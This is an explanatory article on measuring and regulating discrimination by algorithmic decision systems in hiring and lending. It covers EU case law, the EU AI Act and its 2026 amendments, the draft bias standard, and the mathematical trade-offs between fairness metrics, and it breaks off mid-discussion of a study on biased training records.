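Hiring offers more choices of whom to count. In Wachter and colleagues' example of a job at Amazon, an analyst might count everyone the advert could reach, everyone who applied, or only the applicants who met the minimum requirements. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply for jobs, 400 of the men and 100 of the women meet the requirements, and the employer hires 80 of the qualified men and 20 of the qualified women. Among all applicants, the selection rates are 11.4% for men and 6.7% for women, a ratio of 0.58. Among those who meet the requirements, both rates are 20% and the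 ratio is 1. If women make up half the local workforce, their 20% share of the jobs looks low again.

The right comparison group depends on what the claimant is challenging. If she objects to how managers choose among qualified people, the relevant ratio is 1. If she objects to one of the requirements, the employer can't use that requirement to decide who belongs in the group. Otherwise, the British government could have made its disparity disappear by comparing only men and women with two years' service.

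Courts have sometimes looked only at the people a rule harms and asked whether most of them belong to the protected group. Wachter and colleagues call this test "negative dominance" and argue that it fails minorities. In their example, a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees could disadvantage all 10 Black employees and still pass the test by also disadvantaging 10 white employees.

The paper favours comparing a group's share of the people who lose with its share of the people who benefit. The Court recommended a similar two-sided comparison in Seymour-Smith but has not used it consistently.

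Online advertising adds another problem, because people who never see a job advert have no reason to suspect discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness therefore tested Facebook by buying job adverts without targeting them by sex. Facebook showed some overwhelmingly to men and others overwhelmingly to women, along stereotyped lines. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated on grounds of sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and classed the practice as indirect discrimination. The main evidence was the split between men and women in each advert's audience. Neither body's findings bind a court.

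That measure also depends on a comparison group. An audience that is 90% male shows a larger disparity if half of Facebook's users are men than if most of them are. A platform might prefer to compare only the users likely to click on the advert, which would shrink the gap. But if the platform relies on stereotypes to predict who will click, the comparison group would reflect those stereotypes too.

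### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues want to standardise the evidence in discrimination cases but leave the verdict to judges. Judges have traditionally relied on intuition, which works for a height requirement but not for a model that draws on browsing history. Wachter and colleagues therefore adapted a measure called conditional demographic disparity from earlier work by computer scientists, and they propose that organisations routinely report it.

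The calculation first sorts people into sets that share a relevant attribute, R. Within each set, A_R is the protected group's share of the people who got the favourable decision, and D_R is its share of those who did not. There is a disparity in that set if D_R is greater than A_R. An average weighted by the size of each set then summarises the result.

Suppose that at the invented lender, B's applicants more often wanted unsecured loans, which the lender grants less readily.

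| Loan type | A: approved / rejected | B: approved / rejected | B's share of approvals | B's share of rejections | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured (1,200 applicants) | 680 / 120 | 320 / 80 | 32.0% | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Unsecured (800 applicants) | 100 / 100 | 240 / 360 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| All, ignoring loan type | 780 / 220 | 560 / 440 | 41.8% | 66.7% | 24.9 |

Secured loans make up 60% of applications and unsecured loans 40%, so the weighted difference is 0.6 × 8.0 + 0.4 × 7.7, or 7.9 points. Loan type therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original 24.9 points. B's applicants still do worse, by an average of 7.9 points, when they ask for the same kind of loan.

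Sometimes the disparity changes direction, as Wachter and colleagues found when they applied the measure to six of the Berkeley departments. Women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones, but the figures were 40% and 42% after adjustment for department.

The paper sets no limit for the measure and does not treat it as a pass-or-fail test. A court would still have to decide whether 7.9 points is too much and whether it was fair to adjust for loan type.

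Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, used the measure alongside demographic parity to examine models they had trained to reduce disparities. The training method performed differently on each of the three datasets, and they concluded that the legality of such a system would depend on the case and its justification.

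### Which factors may explain a gap

The choice of what to adjust for can decide the result. If the lender adjusted for its own credit score, for example, it would compare only applicants with the same score. Everyone above the cut-off gets a loan and everyone below it does not, so those applicants would all get the same decision. The measure would never find a disparity, however biased the score was.

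Adjusting for loan type is more reasonable, but whether it is right depends on why B's applicants want unsecured loans. They may be borrowing for different purposes. If the lender's staff steered them away from secured loans, however, adjusting for loan type would hide part of the discrimination. Or fewer of them may own homes to offer as security, perhaps because of past discrimination by others. The lender did not cause that difference, and security does reduce its losses. A court might accept loan type as a factor and still ask whether the lender could assess unsecured applicants in some other way.

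Causal methods try to separate these routes. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, studied how AI models score job applicants' résumés. They divide the effect of a protected characteristic, such as sex, on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through job-related qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and work experience, and the proxies are name and address. To estimate the part that runs through qualifications, the researchers ask how an applicant's score would change if they had the education and experience they would have had as a member of the other group, but kept the same name and address. Because qualifications and proxies can influence each other, the answer depends on which changes first, so the researchers average over both orders.

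This kind of analysis can find discrimination that an overall comparison misses. Suppose a model gives women three extra points on average because of their education and takes three points off because of their names. Men and women would have the same average score, even though the model penalises women's names. Yu and colleagues tested eight models on about 60,800 artificial résumés built from US population statistics and found five patterns of discrimination that overall measures did not capture.

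However, someone still has to decide which factors are job-related. Yu and colleagues call their division of factors only one plausible option. It treats education as legitimate, yet Duke Power's diploma requirement was unlawful. It also treats years of work experience as legitimate, although Seymour-Smith and Perez were challenging a length-of-service requirement. A causal model can estimate how much of a gap passes through a requirement, but the employer must separately show that the requirement is necessary for the job.

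This is good evidence that judgement is unavoidable, but the judgement doesn't have to wait for a court. An organisation can decide which factors to allow before it sees the results, and write down why.

### Planning without a number

Businesses object that they cannot plan around a standard that judges apply only after the fact. The Seymour-Smith litigation supports this objection. Using the same agreed figures, the High Court found that the disparity was not considerable, the Court of Appeal found that it was, and the House of Lords split three to two. Lord Nicholls put the figures in "borderline country" and accepted that different minds might reach different conclusions. The final ruling came almost nine years after the women lost their jobs. A lender that updates its model every few months can hardly wait that long to find out whether an old version was lawful.

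The employment platform that took part in *Co-designing for Compliance* has more than 10 million candidates. Its staff asked for recommended thresholds that would trigger an alert and for the minimum number of candidates needed for a metric to be meaningful, but case law doesn't set either figure.

Vague standards can also help firms that discriminate. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a firm picks whichever metric makes its model look fair. Wachter and colleagues share this concern, which is one reason they want everyone to report the same measure. Few potential claimants know that an algorithm has rejected them, and fewer can pay for a statistical analysis. With few claims, courts have few chances to clarify the standard.

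The best reply is that a firm can prepare its justification even though it can't predict the verdict. CHEZ had no evidence of current tampering and had kept its meters high after other companies lowered theirs. It could have discovered both facts without knowing how large a disparity a court would tolerate. Likewise, the lender can test whether its score predicts repayment in both groups, look for a model that rejects fewer people in group B who would repay, and record why it adjusts for loan type. Lord Nicholls held that a government must keep reviewing a measure that disadvantages women, and must be more diligent the greater the disparity. A firm could sensibly adopt the same rule.

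This reply is convincing for large, rare decisions, such as whether to adopt a new credit model. It works less well for a platform that runs thousands of job adverts a day, because nobody can prepare a legal justification for each one. Such a platform needs a numerical threshold to decide which adverts its staff should review first. The European cases don't prevent it from choosing one, as long as it doesn't assume that every advert within the threshold is lawful.

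## The EU AI Act's approach

European case law leaves a firm free to set its own numerical thresholds, and the EU AI Act will require many firms to do so. The Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems before they reach users. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must decide how to measure the risks, set thresholds, test the system against them and document the results. The Act does not name a fairness metric or limit the size of a disparity.

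The EU AI Act's approach comes from product safety law. As Meding explains, the Act belongs partly to the same legal framework as EU rules on toys and medical devices. Manufacturers of such products work out how their products could hurt people, reduce the risks and keep a file for the authorities. Under the AI Act, the possible harms include discrimination. Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the rules to non-EU providers that sell in the EU.

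### The provider's duties

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads CVs and recommends candidates for interview. Under Article 9, the vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Before selling the tool, the vendor must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the tool's purpose.

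Whether a hiring tool counts as fair can depend on which metric the vendor picks. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives an example in which 100 candidates apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. The tool recommends 80% of the qualified candidates and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

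| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified candidates recommended | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All candidates recommended | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Share of recommended candidates who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

A vendor that chose equal opportunity or equalised odds would report no gap. With demographic parity, it would report an adverse impact ratio of 0.53, and with predictive parity, a gap of 22 points. The Act permits any of these choices if the vendor can show that it suits the purpose. This vendor might choose equal opportunity, arguing that employers want to interview qualified people and that a qualified person who is overlooked misses out on a job. It might then set a tolerance of five percentage points.

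Article 10(2)(f) requires the vendor to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The examination might show that past employers undervalued people in group 2. The equal opportunity metric would not detect this because it treats the hiring records as correct. The vendor might then train the tool on later job performance instead of on who was hired.

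The vendor records all this in its technical documentation, which must include the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". Under Article 13, it must also give the employer instructions for use. When appropriate, these must state how the tool performs for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. The employer might therefore learn that the tool finds 80% of qualified candidates in both groups, but not necessarily that it recommends 45% of one group and 24% of the other.

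Article 15 adds a duty for systems that keep learning after they are sold. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A recruitment tool could easily have this problem if it learned from employers' interview decisions. Candidates it ranked low would seldom get an interview, so there would be little data to show which of those rankings were wrong. The provider could ask employers to interview a few low-ranked candidates chosen at random.

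For most high-risk systems in employment and credit, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside auditor has to check it before launch.

### The employer's duties

The employer that uses the tool is a deployer, and its main duties are in Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and monitor how the tool works. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell candidates a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities.

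Article 26 does not explicitly require an employer to calculate a disparity, but an employer could hardly monitor for discrimination without doing so. The vendor's results may not hold for the employer's own applicants.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a system. They describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Meding reads it too narrowly, as covering only public bodies. A public hospital would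 have to assess a recruitment tool, but an ordinary private employer would not. The invented lender would have to assess its credit model.

The assessment has no numerical limit either. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for it on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

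### The 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

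A grace period for older systems may matter as much as the new dates. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a tool before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The vendor of a weak tool therefore has a reason to launch early and leave the design alone. A vendor that retrains its model every few months must work out whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

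The amendments also reduce paperwork. Small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Deployers may reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires.

### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To compare outcomes for two ethnic groups, a firm has to know or estimate who belongs to each. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits firms from processing "special categories" of data. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A firm can therefore test for sex discrimination under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to test for ethnic discrimination.

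One exception in the GDPR covers processing that EU or national law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. Under the 2026 amendments, bias detection and correction count as such an interest, and the new Article 4a provides the legal basis. It replaces Article 10(5), which gave a similar permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer could use it to check a vendor's tool on its own applicants, although Article 4a does not require this. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare for 2027.

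The processing must be strictly necessary, and the firm must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The vendor might start by testing the tool on invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This would show whether names affect the tool's output, but not whether the tool finds the qualified people among real applicants from both groups. The vendor could argue that it needs real data to test the latter. It must then limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and record why the processing was necessary.

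Two other conditions could cause trouble. No other party may receive or access the data, which, read literally, would stop an employer from sending data on its applicants' ethnic origin to the vendor for testing. The firm must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If a rejected candidate sues later, the employer may no longer have the individual records behind its test results, so it would be wise to keep anonymous totals.

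Article 4a adds to the GDPR's requirements. The firm still needs an ordinary legal basis for the processing, for example, and must tell people how it uses their data. The article also does not settle what a firm may do about a gap once it has found one. Applying a lower cut-off score to one ethnic group could still be direct discrimination in the EU, and Title VII forbids it for employment tests in the United States.

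### Gaps in the text

Meding's main criticism is that the Act regulates a system's inputs more closely than its outputs. Article 10(2)(f) covers datasets, while most fairness metrics measure decisions. Researchers have done less work on finding bias in input data, and the Act does not define "bias". Article 15 covers outputs, but only for systems that continue to learn. Meding thinks Article 13 probably does not require fairness metrics, and that even if it did, providers would only have to document the results, not correct them.

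The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system as well as its data, and the risks it must consider include discrimination, as Meding acknowledges. The documentation must also cover discriminatory impacts. It would be hard to defend a recruitment tool whose vendor had never looked at its recommendations. But the Act requires providers to check outputs for discrimination only indirectly, and a provider that wanted to do the minimum could argue about how much output testing Article 9 demands.

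A second gap, which is harder to close, is that providers do most of the testing but don't always know how customers will use a system. The recruitment vendor cannot foresee every employer's applicants, or how many candidates each will interview. Meding concludes that tests by the provider alone may be incomplete or wrong for the context. Article 4a now makes it easier for employers to run their own tests, but the law still doesn't require them to.

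### The draft standard on bias

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. Their joint committee on AI is drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283. Following such a standard is voluntary, but most providers have a strong reason to do so. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers.

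The draft sets no limit on disparity. As Napolitano describes it, a provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is longer than the one in the directives on goods and services, so a lender would consider age and disability as well as ethnic origin and sex. The provider then chooses and justifies a metric for each risk, because it cannot optimise every metric at once, and sets its error tolerances before testing. It records these decisions in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

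The draft requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming that it is. This could make small tests much harder to pass. Suppose the recruitment vendor tests its tool on the 200 candidates in the table and finds no gap between qualified candidates in the two groups. With only 50 qualified people in one group and 20 in the other, the standard error of the gap is about 10.6 points. An ordinary significance test would flag a gap only if it reached about 21 points. If the vendor instead had to show with 95% confidence that the true gap was below its five-point tolerance, it would fail, because the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 17 points. With 2,000 candidates in each group and the same rates, that upper limit would fall below four points and the tool would pass.

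The draft makes testing mandatory for data and outputs but only recommends it for real-world outcomes, so the vendor would have to check whom its tool recommends but not whom employers hire.

The standard's scope is also narrower than that of discrimination law. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, it includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, also describes the draft as addressing unintended bias. The law on indirect discrimination has no such limit, so an employer that deliberately specified five years of unbroken work experience would still have to justify the effect on women.

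The draft bias standard opened for public comment in October 2026. National bodies still have to vote on a final version, and the Commission has to accept it. Public comment on the quality management standard, the first to support the Act, closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and the Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October. At a similar pace, the bias standard would be ready in autumn 2027, shortly before providers need it.

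### Process instead of a limit

The main advantage of this approach is timing. A provider that must commit to a metric and a tolerance before testing cannot search the results for a metric that makes its system look fair, the "fairness hacking" Meding warns about. It must also look for disparities before the first candidate applies, instead of waiting for a lawsuit. The duty also allows different metrics for a cancer test and a recruitment tool, unlike the four-fifths rule.

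However, a threshold fixed in advance can still be far too generous. The Act does not expressly prevent the vendor from setting its tolerance at 20 points, or from running private trials before it writes down its official metric. An authority could object that 20 points does not suit the tool's purpose, but it would have no figure in the law to cite. The draft standard on risk management does not supply one either. BSI, the British standards body, summarises it as requiring objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying acceptable levels.

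Meeting the Act's requirements does not settle liability under equality law either. Meding expects traditional discrimination law to keep applying, particularly to outputs. In the example above, the tool meets its tolerance exactly, yet it recommends 45% of one group and 24% of the other. A rejected candidate could use those figures to argue indirect discrimination, and a court would then decide whether the employer's justification was good enough. The vendor's documentation might help the employer by explaining why the vendor chose the metric, but it might also show that the vendor knew of a model with a smaller gap. Since the candidate would normally sue the employer, an employer should ask to see the bias profile before buying the tool.

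Other critics object to European standards bodies writing the details. The article *Standardised bias?* questions whether standardisation is feasible and legitimate when fundamental rights are at stake. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, lists "ambiguity in thresholds" as an open challenge and has a section on whether standards will decide when AI is too biased. The joint committee had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in 2025, and its projects are confidential while in progress. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission told a complainant that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the committee's minutes with the public. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent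 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The current draft partly answers this objection, because the committee has not chosen a metric or a limit for everyone. But the committee has decided that intended disparities may fall outside the standard and that checks on real-world outcomes are optional, and both decisions affect people's rights. Providers make the remaining choices, and they have a commercial interest in the result. This worries Napolitano more, because people affected by a system have no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or how much bias it considered acceptable.

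Market surveillance authorities can see the documentation, and the 2026 amendments clarify that public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request it from these authorities, which must respond without undue delay. An equality body investigating the recruitment tool could therefore learn that the vendor had tested only for equal opportunity, and calculate the selection rates itself. A rejected candidate has no comparable right to the file and would have to persuade such a body to investigate, or go to court.

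## The case for choosing the metric by purpose and cost of error

The AI Act requires providers to justify their choice of metric but provides no method for choosing one. Many statisticians would start by working out what the decision is for, what mistakes it can produce and who those mistakes would harm. A firm has to choose because, when base rates differ between groups, satisfying every metric at once is mathematically impossible in almost every realistic case.

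### Why the metrics conflict

For any group of loan applicants, let p be the base rate, t the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. Approved repayers then make up p × t of the group, and approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × f. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an approved applicant repays:

odds of repayment among the approved = p/(1 − p) × t/f

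Equalised odds means that t and f are the same in both groups. Predictive parity means that the odds on the left are the same. If both hold, p/(1 − p) must also be the same, so the base rates must be equal. The one useful exception is a lender that approves no defaulters, since everyone it approves in either group repays. A lender could do this only with almost perfect predictions or by turning nearly everyone away. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equivalent equation for tools that predict reoffending.

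Group A at the hypothetical lender has four repayers for every defaulter, and group B has 1.5. Suppose the lender changes its decisions for group B so that it approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 720 of 800 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Defaulters approved | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All applicants approved | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |
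| Repayment among the approved | 720 of 780 (92%) | 540 of 660 (82%) |

The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.85, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But B's approved applicants now default more than twice as often as A's. To bring their repayment rate up to 92%, the lender would have to raise t/f to 8 in B, for example by approving 80% of repayers and only 10% of defaulters. It would then approve 52% of B, and the adverse impact ratio would fall to 0.67.

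Equalised odds conflicts with demographic parity too. A group's selection rate is f + p × (t − f), so when t and f are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (t − f). For the lender, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the lender approves defaulters as readily as repayers. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) describe a bank that shortlists 30% of good and 30% of bad mortgage applicants in each of two age groups. The bank satisfies both metrics, but its shortlist is no better than a random selection. The researchers want organisations to check base rates before they rely on selection rates.

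*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The first of its three conditions is calibration, which means that in each group, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for other scores. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who default have the same average score in both groups.

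A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If repayers average a score of x and defaulters average y in both groups, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). That gives y = 4(1 − x) in group A and y = 1.5(1 − x) in group B. Both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect, so allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the problem. Their proof also applies to a human loan officer who estimates probabilities.

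### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs followed a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that these error rates were the wrong test. It favoured predictive parity, which COMPAS satisfied because defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate whether they were Black or white.

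Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova points out that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates. To keep predictive parity and still lower the false alarm rate among Black defendants to the rate among white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

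Chouldechova would give up predictive parity instead, at least in some cases, because of how a high-risk rating affects people. If the rating added a year in custody, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Predictive parity, Northpointe's metric, makes more sense for a judge who wants a rating to mean the same thing for everyone. Neither metric is wrong in general, so the choice depends on what people will do with the score.

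### Who suffers from each error

The same reasoning works outside the courts. The table compares four decisions by the harm that each kind of error does.

| Decision | If the system wrongly refuses or flags someone | If it wrongly approves or clears someone | What to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting for interviews | A capable candidate loses a chance at the job | The employer wastes an hour | Share of capable candidates invited |
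| Lending | Someone who would repay goes without credit | The lender loses money, and the borrower pays fees and has trouble borrowing again | Both error rates |
| Blocking suspicious card payments | An honest customer can't pay | The bank or a customer loses money | Share of honest customers blocked |
| Screening for diabetes | A healthy person has an unnecessary blood test | A sick person goes untreated | Share of people with diabetes offered a test |

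Choosing the metric by its purpose and the harm each error does leads to equal opportunity for interviews, and also for card payments if honest customers count as the people who qualify. In medical screening, the worse error is usually a missed case, since a blood test is a small burden compared with untreated diabetes.

The right metric for a score can depend on how the score is used. In her argument about false alarms, Chouldechova assumes that a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. But US federal courts also use a risk score to decide which offenders get help to stay out of trouble, and there the people who lose out are those who needed help but got a low score. Purpose matters in advertising too. Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether a platform is as likely to show a football advert to a woman who likes American football as to an equally interested man. The harm to her is small if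 she misses a football advert, but she may lose out on a salary if the advert is for a job.

The guide to choosing a metric in Fairlearn's documentation recommends starting with the harms people could suffer and working back to the model. A firm compares selection rates if it distrusts its recorded outcomes. Otherwise, it uses equalised odds if wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections matter about equally, or equal opportunity if wrongful approvals do much less harm.

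The guide works well for interviews but is little help to the lender. If the lender loses much more on each default than it earns on a good loan, wrongly approving an applicant hurts the lender more than wrongly rejecting one, and the guide doesn't cover that case. Its summary of metrics also omits predictive parity, the metric Northpointe chose. No guide can specify how much worse one error is than another for a particular firm, so the firm needs to put a figure on each.

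### Break-even and profit

Suppose the lender gains 200 on each repaid loan and loses 1,000 on each default. If an applicant repays with probability q, the expected profit on the loan is 200q − 1,000(1 − q). This is zero when q = 1,000/1,200, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of about 83%.

With its original decisions, the lender makes 720 × 200 − 60 × 1,000 = 84,000 in group A and 480 × 200 − 80 × 1,000 = 16,000 in group B, or 100,000 in total. With equal error rates, it makes the same amount in A but loses 12,000 in B (540 × 200 − 120 × 1,000), so its total profit falls to 72,000.

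The whole difference comes from 100 extra loans in B, of which 60 are repaid and 40 default. That repayment rate is far below break-even. To make these loans, the lender would have to lower B's cut-off score from 620 to about 594 while keeping A's at 620, which would raise the legal problem of treating people differently by ethnic origin.

The calculation leaves out the borrowers. The 60 extra repayers gain access to credit, and if the loan is worth at least 467 to each of them, their combined gain covers the lender's 28,000 loss. But 40 other people in B now default. If that costs each of them 400 in fees and lost access to credit, the loan would have to be worth at least 733 to each repayer to cover both losses. These figures are hard to estimate, but a firm that picks equalised odds without estimating them is still assuming values for them.

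### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue against equalising error rates. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, working out the level of risk at which the costs of a decision outweigh its benefits, and applying that level to everyone. Two people with the same risk would then get the same decision, whatever group they belong to.

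Their main argument is statistical. Suppose the lender can sort applicants into only two kinds, safer ones with a 90% chance of repaying and riskier ones with a 40% chance. Group A has 800 safer applicants and 200 riskier ones, while Group B has 400 and 600. The base rates are still 80% and 60%. The lender approves all the safer applicants and none of the riskier ones, so it applies the same standard to both groups. Yet it approves 720 of the 800 applicants in A who would repay (90%) and only 360 of the 600 in B (60%).

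The gap in approval rates among repayers comes from how risk is distributed within each group. Whether a lender treats people equally depends on how it treats applicants close to the cut-off, but an error rate averages over everyone in the group, including people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Closing the gap would hurt somebody. The lender could approve 450 of B's riskier applicants, but 270 of them would default. It would lose less money by turning away a third of A's safer applicants, which would satisfy equal opportunity without helping anyone in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel find a similar problem in the Broward County data. If society were willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the right cut-off would be a 25% risk for everyone. The best way to equalise false alarms would be to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for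 black defendants. Black neighbourhoods might suffer too, since victims of violent crime mostly know the offender.

Defenders of equal error rates have a good answer to the two-kinds example. A has only 80 repayers among its riskier applicants, while B has 240 because the lender knows too little to tell them apart from defaulters. Requiring the lender to equalise error rates would give it a reason to collect better data on B.

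Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates can differ even when predictions are equally good. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, their Broward County model ranked the reoffender as riskier 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants, yet false alarms were much more common among Black defendants. They could equalise the false alarm rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, until the model ranked these pairs correctly only 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. So equal error rates don't guarantee better information, though a large gap is still a good reason to look for it.

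A single cut-off is only as fair as the score it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated for both groups. The bank can still refuse nearly every creditworthy Black applicant who lives in a poor area. The case for one cut-off therefore depends on the firm using all the relevant information it has.

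Sometimes the relevant information includes the protected characteristic itself. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cut-off was harsher on women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016. An employer can't do the same with a hiring test, because Title VII forbids adjusting scores by sex. Many firms therefore can't lawfully use the ideal version of the policy and are left with one cut-off on a score that may mean different things for different groups.

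The cut-off also depends on whose costs are counted. The lender's break-even point of 83% includes only its own gains and losses. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant 300, counting that loss lowers the point to 1,000/1,500, or 67%. The lender would still apply one cut-off to everyone but would approve far more people. If refusals hurt people in B more, perhaps because they have fewer other places to borrow, the same method could justify a lower cut-off for B. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this kind of exception and add that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

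In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) separate decisions people broadly agree on from those they don't. Diabetes screening is an easy case because there are enough tests for everyone, and a person should have one if the likely benefit outweighs the inconvenience. College admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for a college that values both, several popular fairness metrics almost always lead to worse results on both than the college could get by pursuing them directly.

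Hiring looks more like college admissions than like diabetes screening, since giving one candidate the job means rejecting another. An employer that follows this advice has to say openly how much it values a more diverse workforce. That is more honest than hiding the judgement inside a metric, but discrimination law limits how the employer may act on that value.

### Biased records

All these calculations rely on records of who repaid, reoffended or did the job well. If the records are biased, error-based metrics inherit the bias, as in Raghavan and Kim's example of managers who undervalued women. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women could do a job, and managers used to hire all 50 of the men but only 30 of the women. A model that copies the managers exactly finds everyone the records label as qualified in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity even though it misses 20 capable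 women.

This problem is hard to measure in practice because nobody knows which decisions would have been different without the bias. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using an earlier experiment on age discrimination. Researchers had sent 40,208 fictional résumés, comparable except for the applicant's age, to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Since the applicants were equally qualified by design, age discrimination explains the gap.

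Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm automating its shortlisting might. They then tried a common remedy, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To test the result, they compared how often each model selected younger and older applicants who, according to the records, should not have had a callback.

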